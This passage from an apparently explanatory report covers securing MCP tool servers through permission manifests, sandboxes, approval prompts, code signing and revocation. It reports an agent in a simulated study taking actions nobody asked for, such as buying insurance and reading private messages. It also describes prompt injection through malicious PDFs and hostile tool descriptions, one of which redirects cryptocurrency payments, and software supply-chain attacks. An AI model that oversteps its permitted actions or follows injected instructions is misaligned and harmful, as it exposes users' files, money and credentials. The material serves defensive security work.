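So far, the invoice server's rules have come from someone who knew that it needs only one folder, one web address and one access key. With a real server, usually no single person knows all of this. The author knows the code but has never seen the bookkeeper's computer, and the bookkeeper can't read the code, though she knows where her invoices are. The author can pass information to the user and the sandbox through a manifest, a file that declares what the server needs.

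### Author, user or administrator

Authors know best which files and services their code uses, but they have a reason to request too many permissions. A missing permission breaks the program and brings complaints, while few users notice an unnecessary one. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of agent skills, notes that researchers found over-requesting in every earlier system they measured, including Android. Those systems enforced their permissions. A skill's permission field restricts nothing, so a skill can reach far more than its author listed. A server's manifest is therefore likely to list too many permissions if a sandbox enforces it and too few if none does.

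Honest authors also let their documentation go out of date. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) gives this as one reason why tool descriptions differ from the code. A malicious author will list whatever access the theft requires. An author's manifest therefore helps most when the author is honest and the attacker comes later, for example through a malicious PDF.

Users know what the server is for. The bookkeeper can tell that an invoice reader doesn't need access to her email archive, but not whether an unfamiliar web address belongs to the text-recognition service. Users also tend to reuse access they already have. *MAP* (2026) describes database servers that only need to read data for reports but log in with an account that can also change or delete it. The model's input influences the database commands, so a confused or manipulated model can cause a deletion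 that the database will allow.

An administrator knows which data a company must protect and can write one set of rules for hundreds of employees. But rules broad enough for everyone's work give most individual servers more access than they need. The effect of the administrator's rules also depends on how they combine with the user's. In an example from OpenAI's *Permissions*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, the company's file and the user's file each add a folder to the same profile. The agent can then work in both folders, and the company's entry doesn't limit what the user may add.

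A registry can also supply the rules. Stacklok's *custom permissions*, a guide to the ToolHive software for running MCP servers in containers, shows how to look up a server's default permissions and tells users to check and, where necessary, override them.

### Rules from code analysis or a trial run

A program that analyses source code can find branches that rarely run, but it can miss things such as the disguised address in the Google Maps server. Many analysers handle only some languages. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested one on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The analyser flagged both Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, which it couldn't parse properly. Running the servers in a monitored sandbox flagged all nine.

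A trial run shows what a server does, but only during the trial. *TOMOYO Linux* (2026) describes an older access control system with three modes. Learning mode adds every permission a program uses to the rules, permissive mode reports violations without blocking them, and enforcing mode blocks them. The administrator has to judge when the trial has run long enough, which took about two weeks for one web server. A two-week trial in March would miss what an accounting tool does at the end of the year. And if a server steals files while in learning mode, the resulting rules will permit the theft.

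Experienced developers find it hard to write such rules even for a tiny program. Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, gave seven developers who had used seccomp an hour to write a system call filter for 115 lines of C. The program checks whether a remote server is accepting connections and keeps a log. All seven wanted to allow only the calls the program needed. Six produced a working filter, but no two were the same, and each allowed between 9 and 27 calls.

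Two of the developers recorded the program's system calls in a trial run and allowed all of them. Their filters included 15 calls that the program needed only while starting up, if at all, including the one that starts other programs. One of the two had ChatGPT turn the recording into a filter, and the program broke after running for a while. It renames its log file when the file reaches a certain size, but the trial had ended before that happened, so the recording missed the call for renaming. Only one of the seven developers restricted the arguments of any calls. Some of the others said that such rules would break when the program changed.

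Seven people are too few to give a failure rate, as Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge. But these were specialists with the full source code of a very short program, and a bookkeeper using a stranger's server would have much less information to work with.

Combining the two methods can reduce the errors of each. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (2020) derives a filter from the code, then adjusts it using a recorded run. *SysComb* (2026) records calls separately for each stage of a program, so a filter can block calls needed only at start-up once the program is running. For MCP servers, *My Credentials, Please* (2026) starts with what a tool's legitimate task requires, adds the files its code and libraries need, and checks that a harmless call still works.

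### AgentBound's manifest

In AgentBound, a system built by Bühler and colleagues, the server's author declares general capabilities and the user narrows them to particular folders and web addresses. To create the list of capabilities, the researchers collected 16 uses of AI agents from the literature and matched each to Android permissions. They compared the resulting list with macOS's permissions and removed permissions that make sense only on a phone. The final list covers files, environment variables, running programs, the network, devices such as the camera, and a few others such as the clipboard.

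The invoice server's manifest would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "description": "Reads PDF invoices and returns their text",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.network.client",
    "mcp.ac.system.env.read"
  ]
}
```

These entries would let the server read files, make outgoing connections and read environment variables. They don't name any folder, address or variable. The host asks the bookkeeper for those before it starts the server, and her answers become the effective rules:

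```
read files in      /home/user/invoices
connect to         ocr.example
read variable      OCR_KEY
```

The author can put a fixed address such as ocr.example in the manifest, so the bookkeeper only has to confirm it. AgentBound then starts the server in a Docker container with that folder, that variable and a firewall that allows only that address. If the host later tries to grant a permission outside the manifest, such as writing files, AgentBound stops the run.

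The prototype enforces detailed rules only for files, environment variables and the network. The clipboard and location entries would need a separate helper program on the user's machine.

### How accurate are generated manifests?

Most existing servers have no manifest, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them. They chose the 300 servers in the PulseMCP directory with the most GitHub stars and could download 296. For each server, a small model wrote five drafts from the code and documentation, and a larger one merged them. This cost about 17 cents per manifest. Of the 296 manifests, 83.1% included outgoing connections, 79.6% environment variables, 74.1% reading files and 49.3% writing them.

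The researchers then sent manifests to 96 projects and asked the developers to check them. About 74% never replied. Seventeen projects accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's reported accuracy of 80.9% matches 17 of the 21 settled answers. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be between about 60% and 92%, even if the developers who replied were typical. The paper also reports that the manifests missed no capabilities, but this means only that no developer pointed one out, and those who accepted a manifest may not have checked every line.

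Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers. The generated versions agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no choices, or about 96%. However, a typical server needs only about three of the 17 capabilities compared, so an empty manifest would already score around 80%. The number of exact matches, 28 of the 48 manifests, is more informative. In 23 of the 29 mismatched choices, the generated version left out a capability the researcher had included. Users will notice these omissions because they cause the server to fail, whereas an unnecessary capability can go unnoticed for years.

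Both checks covered only the general capabilities, not the folders and addresses. Most servers need access to both files and the network, so even an accurate manifest can allow a server to steal every document on the machine. The protection comes mainly from users restricting which folders and addresses a server can reach, and the study did not measure how accurately they do this.

### AgentBound against malicious servers

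Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that steals an SSH key. Without a sandbox, it succeeded. With network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With file access also restricted, it couldn't read the key.

They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections:

| Type of attack | Blocked | Not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software attack, such as a swapped web address or access to the shell | 4 | 2 |
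| Prompt injection, in which text in the model's context contains hostile instructions | 1 | 2 |
| Hostile instructions in a tool's description | 2 | 0 |
| A description that turns hostile after several calls | 1 | 0 |
| One server's description changes how the model uses another server | 0 | 1 |
| Several of these combined | Partly | Partly |

The sandbox blocked attacks that needed a forbidden file, program or address. It did not block an SQL injection, because the server was allowed to use that database. It also failed against a time server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server.

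These results show what the sandbox can do when the rules are good. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests, and a single tester approved the permissions. For four of the servers, they used manifests generated from the original, harmless versions. That is a fair test of a compromised server, but a malicious author would supply the manifest and could list their own machine as a required address.

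Once a server was running, the sandbox added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 on a Debian Linux machine. The operations were reading and writing a file, reading an environment variable and fetching a web page. Starting the container takes additional time, but neither delay is a good reason to do without the sandbox.

A more serious weakness is that AgentBound installs the server's package from npm or PyPI, the Python registry, before it restricts the network. It looks up the allowed addresses and blocks all others only after the installation. Docker normally attaches folders and variables when a container starts, so an installation script could read the invoices and the access key and send them to an attacker before the firewall rules exist. The paper reports no test of this case. Installing the package in a separate container would prevent such a leak.

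### One entry too broad

Suppose ocr.example starts storing uploaded pages with a cloud company that gives each customer a subdomain of cloudstore.example. The invoice server's author adds `*.cloudstore.example` to the manifest, because the storage address might change again. The entry looks reasonable, and the bookkeeper confirms it.

An attacker can now rent `backup-77.cloudstore.example` for a few dollars. His malicious PDF takes over the server and sends every invoice and the access key to that address. The container still keeps the server away from the email archive, and the firewall still blocks the rest of the internet, but the rules no longer protect the invoices, the most sensitive thing the server could reach. An exact entry for the service's own subdomain would have blocked the upload.

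Stacklok's guide shows a server with access to the wildcard `.google.com`, where the leading dot admits every subdomain. Those subdomains include docs.google.com, where anyone can create a form that collects whatever a visitor submits.

Sharing too broad a folder exposes files the server doesn't need. If the bookkeeper shares `/home/user` instead of `/home/user/invoices`, a hijacked server can read her email and SSH keys. An exact address rule lets the server send them only to ocr.example. This is much safer than an open network, but an attacker with an account there may still be able to retrieve them.

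Automatic tests can find some unnecessary permissions. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) removes one permission at a time and reruns the task. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. The paper applies this method to instruction files for coding agents, where hostile text may demand extra access. The method flagged all 314 hostile files and 3 of 85 harmless ones, and cost about 22 cents per file.

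The same approach could work for tool servers, but it wouldn't catch the bookkeeper's wildcard. Removing the entry would stop the server from uploading pages, so the entry would appear necessary. To find the problem, someone would have to think of a narrower entry and test the server with that instead.

### A separate sandbox for each action

Rules for a whole server can't depend on what the user is doing. A tool that uploads code to GitHub is useful for a public project but harmful if the project contains a secret key. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) proposes rules that can change with every call.

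Their system first analyzes a tool's code to trace which parts can read files, write files or use the network, and lists these effects in a short "synopsis". In their main example, the description of a file-writing tool mentions only writing, but the synopsis also lists a network connection, because the researchers had added code that reports usage statistics to an outside machine.

The synopsis shows that the tool writes files, but it doesn't show where, because the folder depends on the call. The tool's developer therefore wraps each file or network operation in a small sandbox. Before a call, the host compares the synopsis with the user's policy and either refuses the call or sends limits for it, such as "write only in this workspace". The sandbox applies those limits when the operation runs. A second analysis checks that the developer wrapped every such operation and that the code can't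 alter the limits.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three tasks, each with one version in which the tool should succeed and another in which it should be stopped:

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

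The fixed sandbox did poorly partly because the researchers left its network open. An egress allowlist that omitted the statistics machine would have blocked the leak to it. An allowlist wouldn't have helped with the GitHub task, though, because both versions send data to GitHub.

Three tasks chosen by the designers show only that the idea can work. The prototype is also given a correct policy for every call, so it doesn't address who would write those policies. It analyses only Rust, while most MCP servers are written in JavaScript or Python, which are much harder to analyse reliably. Developers must also rewrite their tools to use the small sandboxes.

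For most operations, these sandboxes are checks inside the server's own process, so a malicious PDF that took over the process could bypass them. The whole server would still need to run in a container.

### Approval prompts or fixed rules?

An approval prompt lets the user consider the situation, which a fixed rule can't do. But users give frequent prompts little attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

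An AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making that reviewer the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers who were might be more careful, though they too would probably tire of the prompts.

Users who write rules to avoid prompts often make them too broad. Nearly half of the users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node.js program, which Anthropic considers almost the same as allowing everything. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a wider pattern of "consent erosion", in which habitual approvals and "Always Allow" gradually extend an agent's access beyond what the user intended. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed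 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and should not count as a lasting preference.

Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent tried seven things nobody had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of these. People who first set rules for four categories, such as spending money, blocked about 40%.

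The rules did little because people put off deciding. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that came up. Some participants joined the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Yan's categories also forced a difficult choice. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the insurance, but also the airport ride the user wanted. Rules about which files and addresses a tool server may reach are usually easier. For example, the bookkeeper loses nothing by permanently refusing the invoice server access to her email archive.

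Fixed rules need upkeep, however. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) looked for a way to avoid this upkeep in 21 proposed permission systems. None fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model. The five commercial agents they examined tended either to prompt users constantly or to use an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. These agents did let users change permissions later, which most of the proposals didn't address.

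Leaving the decision to the agent's own model would be worse. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that carefully written prompt injections made agents misuse their access in 84.8% of attempts (*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*).

For a server with a narrow job, the host should probably ask a few specific questions during set-up and keep the rules fixed afterwards. The bookkeeper chooses a folder, confirms one web address and supplies one key. The host asks again only if a new release needs something outside those rules. Such requests would be rare enough for her to read, and each should show exactly what has changed, such as a second web address. If she doesn't recognise the address, she can refuse and keep using the old release.

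## What does a signature on a tool server prove, and how is it checked?

The bookkeeper's rules are useful only if the program running under them is the one the author released, which a signature can establish. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) defines software signing as a process that binds a producer's identity to a specific file. A signature shows who released the file but doesn't show whether it is safe to run.

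### From hash to certificate

Suppose the invoice server's developer posts the hash of release 1.4.2 on the download page. The bookkeeper can detect a damaged download by calculating the hash of her copy and comparing it with the posted one. But an attacker who breaks into the website can replace both the program and the hash so that they still match.

A signature solves this because the attacker doesn't have the author's private key. But the bookkeeper needs the matching public key to check the signature, and if she gets it from the same page, the attacker can replace it with his own.

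A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. The authority issues it after checking the applicant's identity. The bookkeeper's computer can verify the authority's signature because the authority's public key came with the operating system. She has to trust the authority to check identities properly, but she no longer needs a safe way to get each author's key.

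### Long-lived publisher certificates

Microsoft announced Authenticode, its signing system for Windows programs, in June 1996 alongside Internet Explorer 3.0. A publisher buys a certificate, often valid for a year or more, and signs every release with the same private key. Windows checks the hash, the signature and the certificate, and can show the user the publisher's name. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) reports that NuGet, Microsoft's registry for .NET code, has accepted similar author signatures since 2018.

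The name on such a certificate is usually that of a company or person, which a bookkeeper may recognise. The weak point is the signing key. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) notes that a stolen key casts doubt on everything it has signed, and that a lost key stops new releases. Most teams faced with this work don't sign, and an unpaid author of a small tool server has even less reason to pay for a certificate and guard a key.

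### Sigstore

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Suppose the invoice server's author publishes through a GitHub workflow, a script that GitHub runs on its own machines to build and release the code. Sigstore describes the process, which here works as follows:

1. Cosign, Sigstore's signing program, creates a new pair of keys inside the workflow.
2. GitHub gives the workflow a token, which is a short-lived signed statement of the repository and workflow it belongs to. An author who signs by hand logs in to an account instead, and the token then contains an email address.
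3. Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity for a few minutes.
4. Cosign signs the release and discards the private key.
5. Cosign records the release's hash, the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

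The certificate has normally expired by the time anyone installs the release, but the log entry shows that the release was signed while the certificate was still valid.

Because there is no key to steal, a thief targets the author's login instead. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted login provider as sufficient proof of identity, so a thief who logs in as the author gets a genuine certificate. This leaves an entry in the public log, but the entry helps only if the author is watching for it. Sigstore's *Threat Model* therefore calls monitoring critical and also tells signers to use two-factor authentication.

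### The Update Framework

The signature on an old release stays valid after the author fixes a bug in a later one. An attacker who controls the download server could therefore offer the bookkeeper version 1.3.0, which has a known flaw in its PDF reader, and the signature would be genuine.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for update systems that also signs information about which release is current. It divides the work among four roles, each with its own signed file:

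- Root lists the keys that may sign for each role.
- Targets lists the releases and their hashes.
- Snapshot gives the current version of the targets file.
- Timestamp points to the current snapshot. It expires quickly, so the publisher has to keep signing a new one.

An updater reads the timestamp file, then the snapshot and targets files, and accepts a release only if the targets file lists its hash. According to The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*, every file has an expiry date, and the updater can refuse files older than those it has already seen. It would therefore reject an attempt to return the bookkeeper to 1.3.0 by serving the old list that included that version. An attacker could also keep serving the current files to hide a later fix, which The Update Framework calls a freeze attack, but those files soon expire.

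Separate roles also limit the damage from a stolen key. The timestamp key has to be on a server that signs throughout the day, but the root keys can stay offline, and TUF can require signatures from several of them. Sigstore establishes who signed a release, while TUF establishes which release is current. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own root keys.

### Provenance attestations

A signature doesn't show how the author got from source code to the finished file. A provenance attestation is a signed statement that records this. The in-toto project defines a common format, in which a statement identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what such a claim should contain for a build and grades how hard it is to falsify. For the invoice server, a simplified attestation might read:

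```
file       invoice-server 1.4.2, sha256 9f2c...
builder    GitHub-hosted build machine
source     the author's repository, commit 71ab...
build      release.yml, run for tag v1.4.2
```

A reviewer can use the attestation to find the exact source code. The attestation also makes a stolen npm password less useful. A thief can upload a file from his own laptop, but he can't produce an attestation from the author's workflow without getting into it.

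At SLSA's Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing credentials. npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2.

An attack on 11 May 2026 exploited the missing isolation. SLSA (2026) describes how the attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a family of web development libraries. They proposed a change to TanStack's code, which a badly configured workflow ran with the project's own privileges. The proposed code planted altered packages in a cache that other builds shared. When the real release workflow later loaded those packages, the hostile code copied the workflow's login token from memory and used it to publish the malicious files.

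Every attestation was valid and named the right repository, workflow and branch, so even a careful check of those details would have missed the malicious packages. According to SLSA, a Level 3 service would have blocked the poisoned cache. A simpler warning sign, which standard verification tools don't check for, was that new releases had appeared during both workflow runs even though the runs failed.

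### Verifying the invoice server

Suppose the author publishes the invoice server as a container image and signs it with Sigstore. The bookkeeper, or a program acting for her, could run this command before starting it:

```
cosign verify \
  --certificate-identity "$EXPECTED_SIGNER" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer "$EXPECTED_LOGIN" \
  registry.example/invoice-server@sha256:9f2c...
```

`EXPECTED_SIGNER` contains the address of `release.yml` in the author's repository at tag v1.4.2. `EXPECTED_LOGIN` is the GitHub service that issues tokens to workflows. The full check has six steps, of which the command covers the first four:

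1. Compare the image's hash with the hash in the signed data.
2. Check the signature with the public key in the certificate.
3. Check that Fulcio issued the certificate and that the log entry dates from the minutes when it was valid.
4. Compare the identity in the certificate with the expected signer and login service.
5. Verify the provenance attestation with `cosign verify-attestation`, then compare its builder, source repository and build settings with the expected values.
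6. Start the container by its hash. The earlier Docker command used the tag `invoice-server:1.4.2`, which the publisher can move to a different image at any time.

People often skip the fourth step. Anyone with a GitHub account can get a genuine Sigstore signature, so an impostor's copy of the invoice server would pass the first three.

The comparison requires knowing the right signer beforehand. SLSA's *Build* describes three ways to establish this. A user can accept the first release's signer and ask for an alert if it changes, which SLSA calls trust on first use. The producer can announce the expected values through a protected channel. Or the package's name can be the location of its source, as in Go. Trust on first use wouldn't have helped with `postmark-mcp`, because the publisher was an impostor from the start. For the invoice server, ocr.example's documentation would be a good place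 to look for the official repository, if the service endorses one.

Coding agents don't do this checking. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, had AI assistants install copies of six research software projects. Some copies came with valid signatures, attestations or lists of components, and others had signatures or attestations from the wrong identity. The assistants opened any of this evidence before installing in only 9 of 1,920 trials, and they never ran a verification command. Requiring approval before each command didn't help, nor did using a more expensive model. The assistants were asked only to install the software, so they might have done better if told explicitly to verify it. But the check is mechanical, and Shan sensibly concludes that the program running the assistant should do it.

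### What the checks catch

| What went wrong | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Someone altered the file after the author signed it | Hash and signature |
| An impostor signed a copy under his own identity | Comparison with the expected signer |
| A thief uploaded his own build with the author's npm password | A missing or wrong attestation, if the user requires one |
| Someone built the release from an unofficial copy of the source | Comparison with the expected repository |
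| An attacker ran code inside the author's build, as at TanStack | Nothing |
| A thief used the author's GitHub account to change the source and release it | Nothing |
| The author added hostile code | Nothing |
| A dependency already contained hostile code at the time of the build | Nothing |
| The server downloads hostile code after it starts | Nothing |

Two rows of the table depend on which account is stolen. A stolen npm password gives access to the registry but not to the build, so the evidence doesn't match. A stolen GitHub account can give access to both. Under newer SLSA rules, a project can record whether a second person reviewed each source change. That would make a stolen GitHub account harder to exploit, but many tool servers have only one author.

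Dependencies are a large gap in what a signature proves, because a typical server includes dozens of packages. If one is malicious, the author's workflow will still build it into the release and sign it correctly. SLSA makes checking dependencies optional, and its provenance format doesn't require a complete list of them.

A signature does not cover code downloaded at run time. The fake exchange servers could have had valid signatures, because the password stealer was downloaded only after they started. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) also notes that a signature covers a hidden routine just as it covers the code around it.

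Signatures also don't show which registry delivered a package, a gap McCann identifies. In a dependency confusion attack, an attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a company's private one and a higher version number, so the company's tools install the public one. McCann proposes that registries sign everything they distribute and that users specify which registry may supply which names. This would help companies that use several registries. But a company that already checks each package's provenance against its expected source repository would catch the usual form of the attack anyway, because the attacker can't produce provenance from that repository.

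### npm, PyPI and container images

Most of these checks depend on what the registry can store and on what installation tools do with it.

| | npm | PyPI | Container images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | npm signs every release, and the author's build can add a Sigstore signature | The author's build, through Sigstore | Whoever builds the image, usually with Cosign |
| Attestations | Source and build, plus a record of publication | The workflow that published the file | Any in-toto statement |
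| Attached list of components | No | No | Yes |
| Sampled packages with provenance | 43% | 40% | Not measured |
| Check before the code runs | Only through optional settings in other package managers | None in standard installers in November 2024 | Policy tools for Kubernetes can refuse an image |

The percentages come from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) and give the share of sampled packages with provenance on at least one release. The samples contain only packages with regular releases, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be across each whole registry.

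npm's own signature is easy to overrate. It shows that npm served this file under this name, which would have been just as true of `postmark-mcp`. npm's *Generating provenance statements* gives sample output for a project in which all 1,267 packages have valid registry signatures but only 74 have attestations. It also warns that provenance doesn't guarantee that a package is free of malicious code.

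npm's check may also come too late to stop a hostile installation script, because npm's *Viewing package provenance* tells users to install their packages before running `npm audit signatures`. The command doesn't compare the package's source repository with the one the user expects, but users can do this by hand, using the links to the source and build file on the package's web page.

PyPI checks attestations when it receives them and passes them on to users. Trail of Bits' *Attestations*, which describes a system the company's engineers helped build, acknowledged in 2024 that installation programs such as `pip` didn't verify the attestations, so users had to trust PyPI to serve them honestly.

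Container images can carry the most evidence. In *OCI Images as MCP Packaging*, Osorio recommends them for tool servers because the registry can store a component list, scan results and other attestations next to each image. He created Stacklok's ToolHive, which runs servers in containers. He also says npm provenance works only with GitHub, but npm's documentation also lists GitLab.

Osorio proposes converting npm servers into signed images. This gives users a fixed hash and a list of contents, but the signature then comes from whoever did the conversion. Converting `postmark-mcp` would not have stopped it from copying every email. The policy tools he mentions are for Kubernetes, so a bookkeeper with only Docker on her laptop would have to run Cosign herself or use a host that runs it for her.

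### Can missing evidence reveal a stolen account?

npm and PyPI both support trusted publishing, in which a registered workflow uploads releases with its own short-lived login instead of a stored password or token. If a package has always used it and a new release suddenly comes without it, someone may have stolen the author's credentials. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative to npm's own package manager, has had an optional rule that refuses such a release. The rule ranks trusted publishing above provenance alone, and provenance above no evidence. It blocks any release that ranks lower than an earlier one.

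Santos-Grueiro published his study of this rule in June 2026 and later added tests from September and October. He installed the latest versions of 1,000 popular and 997 recently updated npm packages with the rule switched on. He also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, 10 on npm and 2 on PyPI, and reviewed npm's malware advisories since April 2023. He used a separate set of release histories from five registries to measure how often signers change.

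| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Popular packages that pnpm refused to install | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |
| Recently updated packages that pnpm refused to install | 76 of 997 (7.6%) |
| Attacked packages with evidence on an earlier release | 289 of 1,654 (17.5%) |
| Malicious releases flagged in the reconstructed attacks | 17 of 41 |
| Malicious releases avoided by a strict one-day wait | 36 of 41 |
| Packages that would raise an alert if users required exactly the same signer | 125 of 165 (75.8%) |

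One release caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. In July 2023, a maintainer of `semver`, which compares version numbers, manually published a security fix for an older version. Newer versions already had provenance, so pnpm treats the fix as a possible takeover. Comparing releases only within the same major version would let this fix through, but it would also let through one of the malicious releases of `axios`, a popular package that attackers hijacked in March 2026.

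The main limitation is that most attacked packages had no earlier evidence to compare with. The 17.5% figure is uncertain, with a range of 6.5% to 43.9%, because a few large campaigns account for most of the packages. The rule also checks only that evidence exists, not who produced it. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding evidence, such as provenance from their own repository. In the advisories, he found 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through the project's own trusted workflow, and the rule flagged none of them.

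Waiting a day worked better because half of the malicious releases were online for 3.1 hours or less. The `npx -y` command in the first example doesn't wait, so it can install a release minutes after publication. But a waiting period also delays urgent fixes, and it relies on someone else noticing the attack. A hostile release of a little-known tool server could easily go unnoticed for longer than one of `axios`, and the study didn't look at tool servers separately.

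Signer alerts are frequent because Sigstore certificates include the branch or tag of the build, so the invoice server's identity changes from v1.4.2 to v1.4.3 even though the same workflow signs both. Without the branch and tag, only 13.9% of the packages would raise an alert. Santos-Grueiro recommends pinning the repository and workflow file while accepting any tag, which would suit the bookkeeper's updates.

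### Code, tool descriptions and messages

A signature on the invoice server's image covers any tool description stored in it. It doesn't cover text that the server downloads or assembles while running, and the user of a remote server has no package to check. The model selects tools based on their descriptions, so an attacker may need to change only the text.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes the proposed Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which a provider signs each tool's input schema, permissions and other details together with a fixed version identifier. A host can then detect that a tool's description has changed since the user approved it. The signature doesn't show that the code matches the description.

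Red Hat has built something similar for agent cards, the documents in which AI agents describe themselves to one another. The build workflow signs the card through Sigstore, and a separate system checks the identity of the running program that presents it. If an attacker swaps the card in storage, the program's identity is still correct but the build signature is wrong. However, the software accepts cards with no build signature, even in its strict mode, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An attacker who can replace a card could probably avoid the signature check by leaving the signature out.

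Messages are a third thing to protect. *SMCP* (2026) proposes adding security information, including the identity of the other party, to each tool call so that components can decide whether to allow it. This is most useful when calls pass through several intermediaries. It adds little between a host and a local server, since the host started the server process and the two share a private channel. Authentication shows where a message came from but doesn't show that its contents are true. For example, a hijacked invoice server could send a correctly signed reply with the wrong total.

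### Attested Tool-Server Admission

Even with good evidence of a server's identity, a host must still decide whether to use the server and for what. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, May 2026) proposes an addition to MCP under which the host would decide this before the first tool call. Metere's company makes the enclawed framework, which already includes the feature. He wanted the framework's agent to use Google's Gmail server without giving the model access to a tool that could delete every message.

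Under the proposal, a server publishes a small signed document at a standard web address. The document states the server's name, publisher and version and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. The host keeps a list of trusted signing keys, and the classes of data that each key may approve. It then checks the following in order and stops at the first failure:

1. The document is readable and describes an MCP server.
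2. It has a signature and identifies the signing key.
3. The key is on the host's list.
4. The key hasn't expired.
5. The key may approve the class of data that the document claims.
6. The signature is valid.
7. The approved class is high enough for the planned use.
8. If the document lists particular web hosts, the server is on one of them.

Even after a server passes, the host allows calls only to tools on a separate allowlist. It refuses any other call before sending anything over the network, even if the server advertises the tool and the model requests it. The host also records each decision in a log designed to reveal tampering. In enclawed's stricter version, a failed check blocks the server, while the open version returns a warning and lets the host continue or stop.

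Metere had a small language model generate attacks on both parts. The host rejected all 27,025 distinct disguised tool names and all 14,378 forged documents. These results are weak evidence about harder attacks, because the host accepts only exact tool names and the model had no valid signing key. An earlier round of testing was more informative because it showed that a genuine document also worked when served from a different host. Metere added the eighth check in response, but the list of hosts is still optional.

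The signed document doesn't include a hash of the server's code, so an operator could replace the program behind the same address and keep using the old document. This makes the document closer to a permit for the operator than a signature on a release. The design also leaves separate monitoring software to handle changes to tool descriptions after admission. It can't yet revoke a single document before its signing key expires.

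It also fits local servers poorly, since they have no web address where they can publish the document. Metere suggests sending it during MCP's opening handshake instead, but the July 2026 version of the standard removed that handshake. Even with a handshake, a local server would already be running by the time the host read its document.

Public servers, including Google's Gmail server, don't publish these documents yet. Metere's Gmail connection therefore skips the document check and relies on a signed local configuration and the tool allowlist. The allowlist is probably the part most worth copying, because a host can adopt it today without the server operator's cooperation.

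## How can a compromised server be withdrawn after people have installed it?

Suppose an attacker takes over the GitHub account of the invoice server's author and publishes release 1.4.3, which copies every invoice to an outside address. The expected workflow signed the release, so its signature still verifies after the author discovers the takeover. Someone therefore has to revoke 1.4.3, withdrawing the trust users have already given it, and every machine that runs it has to be notified.

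MCP doesn't help with withdrawing a compromised server. *MCP-38* points out that the protocol requires no cryptographic identity for servers, so a host knows a server only by its web address or its path on disk. Users therefore depend on what the registry, the signing system and their own software can withdraw.

| Target | Who acts | How a machine finds out | What continues to work |
|---|---|---|---|
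| A publisher's certificate | The certificate authority | It downloads a list or queries the authority | Releases with a timestamp from before the revocation date |
| A publisher's identity | Whoever sets the rules for accepting signatures | It receives the new rules | Copies already running |
| One release | The author, or a company's administrator | It checks a list of blocked hashes or current releases | Copies already running |
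| A registry listing | The registry | Its next download fails | Every installed copy |
| An access key the server held | The service that issued the key | It doesn't need to, because the service refuses the key | Nothing, but the thief keeps any data already copied |

### Certificates and timestamps

The long-lived certificates that Windows publishers use have the oldest revocation system. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2018) describes two ways for a computer to learn that a certificate has been revoked. The first is a certificate revocation list, a file of revoked certificates' serial numbers, each with a date and a reason. Each certificate contains the list's web address, and the computer downloads the whole list from time to time. The second is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), under which the computer queries the certificate authority's server about a single certificate.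 This avoids a large download but needs a connection at the moment of the check.

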